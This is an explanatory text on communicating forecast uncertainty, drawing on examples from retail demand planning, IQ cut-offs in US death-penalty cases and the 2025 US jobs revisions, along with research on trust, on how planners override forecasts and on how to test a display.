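|---|---|
| Produced by the demand model, version 3. No planner has changed it. | Whether the version is new, and how the forecasting team says it has done since the change |
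| Last eight weeks averaged 98. Time of year adds 2. Forecast: 100. | Whether the figures add up, and whether sales rose at this time last year |
| Data: this shop's sales for 104 weeks, leaving out 2 weeks when stock ran out. | Whether the shop ran out in any other week, by opening the list |
| Calculated Monday at 6 a.m. from sales up to Saturday. | Whether anything has changed since Saturday, such as a large order or a price cut |
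| Assumes no promotion next week. | The promotions calendar |
| Does not allow for local events or changes at rival shops. | What the shop manager knows about next week |

The number of weeks should go on the data line, where she can see at once which shop they come from. The method line should give the actual figures for that forecast instead of a standard description, because she will soon stop noticing a sentence that is the same under all 400 forecasts.

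Six lines are too many to read 400 times in a morning. The display could show the calculation and the assumption about promotions, since she can test both in a few seconds, and put the other lines behind a link. If the system detects that a hidden line matters this week, for example because last week's sales data arrived late, it should move that line beside the forecast. Most people in these experiments did not open the available sources, so users should not have to click to see a limit that applies to this particular forecast.

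## Showing uncertainty when someone wants to dispute the number

The stock planner mostly wants the forecast to be right, but a shop manager who earns a bonus whenever sales beat the forecast wants it to be low. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units with a 95% range of 76 to 124. The manager tells head office that sales could easily be 80, since the company's own range includes it. If that fails, he can argue that a range 48 units wide proves nobody knows what the shop will sell, so his guess is as good as the system's.

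Both arguments are partly right. But if forecast errors follow the bell curve assumed earlier, sales will be 80 or lower only about one week in 20. The range also implies that sales of 60 or 150 are very unlikely, so it is still informative.

### Reading a range to suit yourself

A range alone doesn't show which of the values inside it are more likely, so readers have to guess. The psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and his colleagues studied those guesses by showing people ranges and asking whether all the values were equally likely, the middle values were more likely, or the extreme values were more likely. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety assessors, people with no other clues split fairly evenly between "equally likely" and "middle more likely", while a few chose the extremes.

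The choice matters to the shop manager's argument. If sales follow a bell curve, they fall in the lowest quarter of his range, from 76 to 88, about 14% of the time. Someone who assumes every value in the range is equally likely would put that chance at 24%.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people's beliefs about global warming also changed how they guessed the values in a range were distributed, in a direction that suited those beliefs. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause. But researchers can't randomly assign beliefs about the climate, so some other difference between believers and doubters could explain part of the effect.

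Showing which values are more likely helped. The effect shrank when a graph made the correct reading clear, and in one instance the researchers said it was eliminated. Giving a best estimate and a confidence level also made people less likely to see the values as equally likely or the extremes as more likely.

A clearer display may not remove partisan bias when the subject is openly political. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, people read policy data more accurately from number lines than from tables, whether or not the data suited their politics. But even those who were good with numbers were more likely to get the answer right when it favoured their side.

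Words leave more room than numbers for readers to interpret uncertainty according to their beliefs. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%, but in one study the typical reader took it to mean 65% to 75%. Readers' interpretations also varied with their beliefs about climate change. Putting the number beside the phrase reduced the differences in interpretation.

These findings can be reconciled with those of van der Bles and colleagues, who found that prior beliefs affected people's trust in a figure but not their response to its stated uncertainty. The studies addressed different questions, and a reader can trust a range as much as before and still quote only the end she prefers.

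### An IQ score of 71

In 2002, the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide how to identify them. Florida's courts required a prisoner to show an IQ score of 70 or below before they would consider any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had a score of 71.

The cut-off comes from the way IQ scores vary between people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below average. One person's score also varies from test to test, because of health, practice, the examiner's judgement or lucky guesses. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that variation:

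$$\text{standard error of measurement} = s\sqrt{1 - r}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *r* is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in those scores that reflects real differences between people. With *s* = 15 and *r* = 0.97, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014) gives the ranges for a score of 71 as 68.5 to 73.5 with 68% confidence and 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. Based on the score alone, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the person's true score is 70 or below. The chance is closer to one in four after accounting for true scores just above 71 being more common than those just below it. Both chances are far too high for a court to treat a score of 71 as proof that someone's true score is above 70.

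The justices ruled five to four that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including testimony about how he copes with everyday life. The ruling let Hall argue that he was intellectually disabled, which Florida's cut-off had prevented, but it did not declare that he was.

Hall's lawyers relied on a margin of error that test makers publish in their manuals, and the psychologist David Wechsler had reported a range of error for an early IQ test by 1944. That made it hard for Florida to dismiss the margin as a defence tactic. The state also could not name any medical professional who supported its strict cut-off.

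The choice of confidence level still determines who gets a hearing. A 95% range reaches 70 for scores up to 75, while a 68% range does so only for scores up to about 72. The majority used 75, in line with clinical guidance. A firm that attaches consequences to a cut-off must also choose a level, and should do so before it knows whom the choice will affect.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that the Florida courts had considered several of Hall's scores, all above 70. Hall had taken nine tests in 40 years, and after the sentencing court excluded the two lowest scores, the rest ranged from 71 to 80. The objection is serious because repeating a measurement is the usual way to reduce its error. The majority replied that a flawed test, or one given badly in the same way each time, can keep producing the same wrong score.

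### Five scores, and a choice of ranges

The Supreme Court faced that disagreement again in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All were above 70, but the psychologist who had measured the 72 testified that Smith's IQ could be as low as 69 or as high as 75.

Alabama suggested several ways to combine the scores, including their average, their median, the overlap between their ranges and the highest score alone. Applied to Smith, they give these results:

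| Way of reading Smith's scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range around the lowest score | 69 |
| Median score | 74 |
| Average score | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the ranges reported for the 72, the later 74 and the 78 | 72 to 75 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Only the bottom of the lowest range falls below the cut-off. A defence lawyer would start there, a prosecutor would start with the 78, and both could say they were using the published figures.

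A federal trial judge called it a close case. She thought the scores alone could not settle it, so she also considered Smith's schooling and daily life, and in 2021 she found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked that court whether it had treated the 69 as decisive. The appeals court answered that it had weighed all the evidence, and that the low end of one range could never prove intellectual disability by itself.

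The justices then agreed to consider how courts should handle several scores, but on 21 May 2026 they dismissed the case without deciding the question. The vote was 5–4, according to *Hamm v. Smith Explained* by The Arc, a disability charity. The dismissal in effect spared Smith's life, the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026) reported.

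Justice Sonia Sotomayor supported the dismissal because the parties agreed that no single method was required, and none of the experts at trial had used the methods Alabama now proposed. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the lower courts had relied on a hypothetical possibility that all five scores were wrong. He wrote that, under the appeals court's original reasoning, a single score of 72 would have let the claim continue even if the other four scores were 120.

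Thomas's statistical point is partly right. If each score had a standard error of 2.5 and the errors were independent, the average of the five scores would have a 95% range of about 72.4 to 76.8, which excludes 70. The bottom of the lowest range is therefore weak evidence of Smith's true score. But that calculation would not account for any error shared by all the tests, and clinicians do not diagnose intellectual disability from IQ scores alone.

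Each score had a published error, but people could not tell from those errors how to interpret five scores together. A sales display that shows forecasts from three models has the same problem. Unless it also gives a combined range, the shop manager will choose the lowest forecast and then the bottom of its range.

### The US jobs figures of August 2025

Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies to estimate how many jobs US employers have added. Many reply late, so the Bureau revises each estimate in the following two months. Once a year it also corrects the totals against near-complete counts from unemployment insurance records.

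On 1 August 2025, the Bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total of 258,000 fewer jobs. Later that day, President Donald Trump ordered that the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired. He claimed on social media, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad.

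The Bureau had been open about its errors long before this. A technical note in its monthly report put the 90% confidence interval for the monthly change in jobs at about 136,000 either side of the estimate. For July, the range was from a loss of 63,000 jobs to a gain of 209,000. The Bureau's website also listed its monthly revisions back to 1979. The average change between the first and third estimates, in either direction, had been a little over 50,000 jobs.

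The 136,000 was the wrong figure for judging the revisions because it covers the error from surveying only a sample of employers, while monthly revisions come from late replies and updated seasonal adjustments. The list of past revisions was more useful. If revisions followed a bell curve with that average size, one of 125,000 or more would occur about one month in 15. Two large cuts in a row were more unusual, though neighbouring months are not independent because the same late employers and seasonal adjustments can affect both. Economists had good reason to ask what had happened, but the size of the cuts was not evidence of fraud.

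In his post, Trump cited the Bureau's past revisions as a reason to distrust the agency, including a cut of about 818,000 to the job count for March 2024. The Bureau itself had announced that preliminary figure in August 2024, more than two months before the presidential election. Trump did not address the sampling error. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, told NBC that the revisions themselves were hard evidence.

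The same record also helped the Bureau's defenders. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the agency in his first term, called the dismissal groundless, and economists could point to decades of revisions in both directions. McEntarfer still lost her job, and when the Bureau announced a preliminary cut of 911,000 to the March 2025 job count in September 2025, the White House presented it as proof that the president had been right.

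The monthly report's headline gave the 73,000 figure without a range, which appeared only in the technical note. A range in the headline might have prepared the public for a large correction, but it probably would not have changed the mind of a president who said the numbers were rigged.

### Whether openness puts a producer at a disadvantage

Suppose one forecaster expects 73,000 new jobs and publishes a range from −63,000 to 209,000, while a rival announces 110,000 and gives no range. An opponent can say that the first forecaster doesn't know whether employment is rising. The rival may know less, but has published no range for an opponent to quote. Kerr and colleagues note that other researchers fear sceptics or political opponents will use stated uncertainty to cast doubt on information. However, people can accuse a statistics agency of fraud whether or not it publishes a margin of error.

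The closest experimental test so far comes from Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They rewrote official texts meant to persuade, changing them to give both benefits and risks, state the uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings. British adults each read one version and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

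In April 2021, 1,959 people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read a persuasive or a balanced text about vaccination. Average trust in the information was 5.28 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power plant. Trust in the information was 4.70 for the persuasive text and 4.92 for the balanced one, and trust in its producers was 4.35 and 4.63 respectively. These differences were small but statistically reliable.

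Most of the benefit came from people with doubts about vaccines or nuclear power. They trusted the balanced texts more and said they argued with them less in their heads. Only the most enthusiastic vaccine supporters, about 14% of that sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more. If openness mainly gave opponents arguments to use, the doubters should have reacted worst to the balanced texts.

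The nuclear experiment also provides some evidence for the asymmetry argument. People who read the persuasive text expressed more support for building the plant, even though they trusted the text less. So a producer who leaves out the drawbacks may lose some trust and still gain support. In the vaccine experiment, people's intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between the two texts.

These experiments changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a range. The experiments on ranges alone, described earlier, found little or no loss of trust on average. But in the 12-country survey, trust in the number fell more in South Korea than elsewhere, and the researchers could not explain why. They also cite an earlier study in which showing a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists.

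For a statistics agency, it matters more whether people still trust it after a number turns out to be wrong. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), a researcher describes a study in which people trusted a communicator more after the evidence proved wrong if the communicator had explained the uncertainty at the start. This is the best argument for openness in a dispute like the one over jobs, where the revisions arrived after people had used the first figures.

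Leaving out uncertainty can also make people more suspicious. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic on vaccine-hesitant* people's views surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical, and most of that group thought it had left out key information, including uncertainties. However, people may be wrong about why they became sceptical, and some may have complained about missing information whatever officials had published.

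Survey averages are limited evidence here because participants in the experiments by Kerr and colleagues read one text from an unnamed source, and nobody then told them that the range proved incompetence or fraud. The researchers suggest testing persuasive messages from opposing sides. To test the asymmetry fairly, researchers would show people an estimate with a range and a rival's figure without one, add an attack that quotes the range, and measure whom people believe before and after a correction.

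An average also gives little information about who holds power. If showing a range lowers trust by an average of 0.15 points across 10,000 people, a statistics office can easily withstand that, but one president could still dismiss its head. The evidence supports openness for a producer who publishes every month and needs people to believe the next figure too. It supports openness less strongly for someone who has to win a single argument next week, and no display can legally protect a statistics office from political interference.

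### Preparing a number for a dispute

The best time to publish the expected size of revisions is with the first figure, when nobody knows which way they will go. The Bureau's list of past revisions was public, but a reader of the headline had to look for it. Using the rough bell curve from above, a note beside July's figure could have read:

> We estimate that employers added 73,000 jobs in July. We will revise this twice as late replies arrive. The figure changes by less than 70,000 in about two months out of three, and by more than 125,000 in about one month out of 15.

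An agency should use its actual revisions to calculate how often revisions of a given size occur, since very large ones may be more common than a bell curve implies. It should also keep the note about revisions separate from the margin for sampling error, and say which other errors neither one covers.

The display should also show which values within the range are more likely. For the shop manager's forecast, it could give a 50% range of 92 to 108 inside the wider one of 76 to 124, and add that sales fall below 80 about one week in 20. He can still argue for 80, but head office can now ask why he expects such an unusual week. A small graph of the likelihoods would also work for readers who are used to such graphs.

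Producers should say in advance what would count as a real error. Otherwise critics will call every revision a failure, and producers will be tempted to pass off real errors as routine revisions. A duplicated data file is an error whatever its effect on the total. Unusual patterns should also prompt an investigation. If revisions are independent and equally likely to go up or down, at least nine out of ten will go the same way only about one time in 50. An agency could promise to publish an explanation whenever that happens, or whenever one revision exceeds a stated size. Critics could then check the figures against a specific test and hold the agency to its promise.

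If a decision depends on a cut-off, the rules should state the score's margin of error and what people can do if their score is within that margin of the cut-off. For example, a firm that pays a bonus only when a shop scores at least 70 for customer service could let managers within the margin submit other evidence, such as complaint records. The firm should apply the same margin above and below 70, so that a manager can ask for a review of a 69 and head office can check a 71.

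## Recording challenges and testing the display

Suppose the stock planner sees "100 (85 to 115)", remembers that a food festival is coming and decides that 100 is too low. If the screen gives her no way to enter another figure, the shop still gets 100 units. A range, a count or a source label can improve her orders only if she can act on her doubts. The firm also needs to record what she changed and what happened next to tell whether a new display led to better challenges or just more of them.

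### Letting people change the forecast

Experiments suggest that people are more willing to use a system when they can easily override it, though a firm might fear the opposite. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to estimate how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, on a percentile scale. Participants could get help from a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose, before seeing any of its forecasts, between using them all unchanged and relying on their own judgement, and only 32% chose the model. When people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

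The size of the permitted change had little effect on whether people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. The people who could make changes also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model and it forecast better than most participants.

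Limiting changes also improved accuracy. In a third study, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, while those who adjusted them freely missed by 20.3. These people had chosen their method, but the groups that the experimenters offered the limited version also did better than the groups offered the free one.

A sales team shouldn't copy that limit, though. The participants and the model had the same nine facts about each student, so no participant had extra information comparable to news of a rival shop closing. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Under a limit of 10 units, the planner's colleague who rightly expects to sell 130 could enter only 110.

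In August 2025, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of the 280 participants, 180 had to choose whether to use a model. Among those who could shift its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't change them.

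About half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each factor, such as temperature. Among those who had to choose, 63.9% of people with charts and 60.2% of people without them picked the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 180 people, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 11 points to a rise of about 18, so it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they studied them.

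In both papers, most people who refused to use the model rejected forecasts that were better than their own. When they were allowed to change the forecasts, they made a series of mostly small adjustments instead of rejecting the model entirely. Neither paper tested a bad model. The same feeling of control might lead people to use a bad model's forecasts when they would do better to ignore them.

Users can also object to a number without changing it. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, describes a method in which planners only mark that a special event is coming and the software estimates its effect. The chapter reports that this worked surprisingly well at a large retailer. The method should suit promotions, which have many precedents, but planners will still need to enter a figure for a town's first festival, which has none.

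### What planners do when they can override

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies that let planners change forecasts. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Increases were much less likely to help than decreases and more often went in the wrong direction.

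*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper from the same project by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed 61%, 63% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. The table shows how often a change went in the right direction, meaning that sales were higher than the system's forecast after an increase, or lower after a decrease. A change counts as small if it was smaller than the median change for that company and direction.

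| Change | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse. If the system forecasts 100 and sales reach 120, any figure between 100 and 140 is an improvement, but 150 misses by more than the original did. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases were in the wrong direction and another 32% overshot the actual figure. People were more cautious when they lowered forecasts. Nearly half of decreases were in the right direction but stopped short of the actual figure, which always improves the forecast.

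The retailer's increases did worst, with about half going the wrong way. Its planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the amount they expected to sell, which may explain this more than poor judgement about demand. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes the same confusion in experiments where forecasters allowed for stock targets even after being told not to. A display should therefore have separate fields for expected sales and for the order, so that a sensible decision to hold spare stock isn't mistaken for a bad forecast.

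In the working paper, Fildes and colleagues used later data to test a rule that undid the smaller half of the changes. Overall accuracy did not improve, even though small changes are so often wrong. Most of the damage came from large, mistaken increases, which the rule left alone, and some of the small decreases it removed had been useful. Blocking small changes might still save planners time.

More recent work is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Large decreases again did well. There was little sign that planners used relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

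Planners do no better, on average, with AI forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts at a large European retailer. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate and the decreases were generally better. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers work, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those. When they had information unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%. They also adjusted for weather and discounts that the system had already included. A clear line about the forecast's assumptions might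 prevent this mistake.

Override rates range from 5% to 92%, so there is no normal rate for a firm to aim for. The studies also disagree about when human changes help most. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*) found that they helped most with long time horizons and low uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that overrides helped when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, and could do harm when stakeholders put pressure on managers.

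The two may use "uncertainty" in different senses. Nobody can predict random swings in sales, but a manager can often foresee a change before it appears in the data. A firm will have to look at its own overrides to find out which situation it is in.

### What to put in the log

The log should have one entry for each forecast, including those that planners accept, because a list of overrides alone can't show which errors they missed. For the week of the festival, the planner's entry might look like this:

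| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and range shown | 100, with an 80% range of 85 to 115 |
| Version of the display | B, with the range |
| Her own estimate, if the system asked for one first | 130 |
| Change made | 100 to 125 |
| Reason | Local event: food festival on Saturday |
| What she opened | Sales history |
| Outcome | 118 sold, stock left over |

The forecast missed by 18 units and her figure by 7, so her change reduced the error by 11. Forecasters call the average of such differences "forecast value added". It should be calculated separately for increases and decreases, because a combined average would have hidden the main finding of the field studies.

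Asking a planner for her own estimate before every forecast would take too long and would change how she uses the forecast. The system could ask for it in one in 20 cases, chosen at random, and analyse those cases separately. These cases would show whether planners who accept a number already agreed with it or copied it.

A comment box won't produce usable reasons. Three of the four companies in the 2006 working paper let forecasters record notes, but the forecasters could not explain past changes from those notes when the researchers asked. Fildes and colleagues suggest having people choose a reason from a list. For the planner, the list could include a promotion, a local event, a competitor, a data error, recent forecasts that were too low, a wish for extra stock and a request from someone else. The last two are useful because they identify changes that have little to do with expected sales,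 although people who give in to pressure won't always admit it.

A list of reasons that covers only demand will leave out some good ones. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*. Bakers overruled the AI system partly because of what they could see and sense on the spot, and partly for motives of craft unrelated to efficiency. If the list has no place for such motives, people will pick a false reason. Choosing a reason should take only one click, since every extra step discourages warranted overrides as well as needless ones.

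Outcomes are hard to record because an override can change them. Suppose the planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 80, and the shop receives 80 units and sells the last one on Thursday. The log will show sales of 80, so the planner's forecast will look perfect even though customers might have bought 110. The team needs to record when stock ran out, then either leave those weeks out of the accuracy scores or estimate the lost sales. Otherwise, cutting forecasts will look wiser than it is. This could also explain some of the good record of decreases in the field studies, where those companies recorded sales rather than demand.

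The planner's log should record the cost of waste and lost sales as well as forecast accuracy. In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) studied over 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery firm and concluded that the smallest forecast errors do not always give the best business results.

Using the log to show planners how their changes turned out may not be enough to stop harmful ones. The 2006 working paper cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes even though a display showed that these were reducing their accuracy and costing them money. A firm can instead have the system correct for a planner's usual error. If her increases average 30 units when 15 would have been right, the system can apply half of each one. Fildes and colleagues report that a correction of this general kind improved the adjusted forecasts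 in their 2025 reanalysis. However, a planner who knows about the correction may start entering twice what she means, and the system would also halve a large increase that was exactly right.

### Weighing missed errors against needless changes

With outcomes in the log, the team can score a display. Suppose it tests a display without a range and one with a range on 1,000 forecasts each, and 200 of each thousand are bad, which the team has defined in advance as missing by more than 20 units. These are invented results:

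| | Without the range | With the range |
|---|---|---|
| Bad forecasts overridden | 60 | 100 |
| Bad forecasts missed | 140 | 100 |
| Good forecasts overridden | 120 | 200 |
| All overrides | 180 (18%) | 300 (30%) |

The range led users to catch 40 more bad forecasts and to change 80 more good ones. One override in three was warranted under either display, so that share can't settle which is better. The answer depends on the costs. Let a needless override cost 1 unit of money and a missed bad forecast cost *k* units. The total costs are then

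$$\text{without the range: } 140k + 120 \qquad \text{with the range: } 100k + 200$$

Showing the range prevents 40 missed errors but adds 80 needless changes, so it lowers the weighted total of the two only if a missed error counts more than twice as much as a needless change. If a missed error counts five times as much, the total falls from 820 to 700. If the two count equally, it rises from 260 to 300.

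This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every override of a bad forecast repairs it, when a warranted override can still go in the wrong direction. If only a share *r* of these overrides work, and the rest do as much harm as a miss, the range is worth showing only when *k* exceeds 2/*r*. About a third of all changes at the manufacturers went the wrong way. If the same were true of overrides of bad forecasts, at most two-thirds of them would work, and *k* would have to be above 3.

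The firm can estimate *k* from its own prices. Suppose a typical missed error leaves a shop 40 units short, losing £2 of profit on each, and a typical needless change leaves 15 units over, at £1 each, and takes £5 of the planner's time. The costs are £80 and £20, so *k* is 4 and the range is worth showing. The shop has to throw away unsold fresh fish, so a needless increase costs more there and *k* could fall below 2. A display that is profitable for tinned soup could therefore lose money on fish.

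### How many decisions a test needs

A difference between two displays could also be luck. To compare two override rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent decisions needed for each display is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the displays don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. To detect a rise from 30% to 33%, the team needs roughly 3,800 decisions for each display. Planning for such a small effect is realistic, because in the sports studies adding a range changed how often people followed forecasts by only about 3 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36% would take about 960 decisions per display, since doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter.

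Decisions by the same planner tend to be similar, because some people override a lot and others hardly at all. The correction for grouped cases used earlier for shops therefore applies to planners too. If each planner makes 400 decisions and the correlation between them is just 0.05, the team has to multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + 399 × 0.05, or about 21. It then needs some 79,000 decisions per display, from nearly 200 planners. Ten planners, with 4,000 decisions between them, would be enough if the decisions were independent. Collecting ten times as many decisions from each planner would reduce the number of planners needed only to about 190.

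Few firms have 400 planners available for a test. A better design gives every planner both displays, with the software choosing at random which products show a range. Each planner's general habit of overriding then affects both sides of the comparison equally. However, a planner may learn from the products with ranges how uncertain the others are, which would make the difference between the displays seem smaller than it is. Switching the whole screen between the two displays every few weeks, in random order, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

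The override rate is also the easiest thing to test and the least important. To detect a rise from 30% to 33% in the share of *bad* forecasts that planners catch, the team needs 3,800 bad forecasts per display, or 19,000 forecasts per display if one in five is bad. Detecting the rise from 30% to 50% in the invented test would take only about 450 forecasts per display. But even with 1,000 independent decisions per display, the value of *k* at which showing the range becomes worthwhile could lie anywhere from about 1 to 4.

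Studies of explanations have the same problem. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people, instead of 280, for a 95% chance of detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one their charts seemed to have.

A small firm with few decisions to study can learn more by asking planners to review old forecasts whose outcomes it already knows. It can choose the forecasts so that half are bad, which puts 100 bad forecasts in 200 reviews instead of 40. Planners will probably be more suspicious than they would be at work, and their mistakes won't cause stock shortages. The test is therefore better for rejecting a poor display than for predicting how much a good one will save.

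### Signs that the display isn't working

A problem can show up in the log long before a full test could measure its effect. One check is to sort the forecasts by the width of their ranges relative to the forecast. If planners override 30% of the fifth with the narrowest ranges and 30% of the fifth with the widest, the ranges are not helping them decide which forecasts to challenge. They may not have noticed the ranges, in which case moving the forecasts with the widest ranges to the top of the review list is an easy change to try.

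Users may also be reacting to a large error in the previous forecast or to a bias towards optimism, both of which Fildes and Goodwin mention as reasons for changing forecasts. Their reaction to an error can also depend on the system's name. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers made larger changes after poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI system than when they came from a traditional model. The paper covers two experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations. If last week's error predicts this week's overrides better than the range does, the team could try adding the last 20 ranges and outcomes to the display.

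The width of a forecast's range should affect how often a planner checks the product's history more than how often she overrides the forecast. She has more reason to check the history of an uncertain product, but if she knows about a festival, she should change even a forecast with a narrow range.

Another warning sign is many final figures exactly at 85 or 115, the ends of the range. Planners may think they aren't allowed to enter figures outside the range, or they may be entering the top figure to add safety stock. Actual sales help show which is happening. If sales usually exceed 115 when planners enter 115, the planners were probably entering less than they expected to sell, and the team should remove any extra approval for figures outside the range and state beside the field that any figure is allowed. If sales are usually well below 115, planners are probably adding safety stock, and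 a separate field for the order should help. Even when the range is a real limit, figures may not cluster at its ends. In the second study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 5 on average.

Links to sources will get few clicks in any display, as they did in the citation experiment. If planners never open them, even before changing a forecast by half, the linked page is probably slow, or they have learned from past visits that it holds nothing useful. It's worth asking a few planners before changing the display, because some may keep the same sales history in their own spreadsheets. The change to try is putting the most useful figures, such as the last eight weeks of sales, beside the forecast. Requiring a click to continue would increase the number of clicks but give planners no more reason to read the page.

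A display can also lose its effect over time. Suppose planners catch 50% of bad forecasts in the first week that the range is shown, but only 32% in the tenth. They have probably stopped noticing the range because it appears on every line, so the team could try highlighting it only when it is unusually wide for that product.

Fewer overrides can be a good sign. At the bakery firm, Fahse and Schmitt found that people quickly came to rely on the AI forecasts. *Modern Centaurs* (Beese and Fahse, 2023) reports that participants at first overestimated how much they could improve on an AI system's sales forecasts, and that the combined results got better as they changed their minds. If overrides fall but planners still catch as many bad forecasts, they have learned which numbers to leave alone. To separate learning from fading attention, the team should keep some products on the old display for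 the whole test. If planners also catch fewer bad forecasts there, the cause is something other than the range, such as a busy season that leaves them less time to check.
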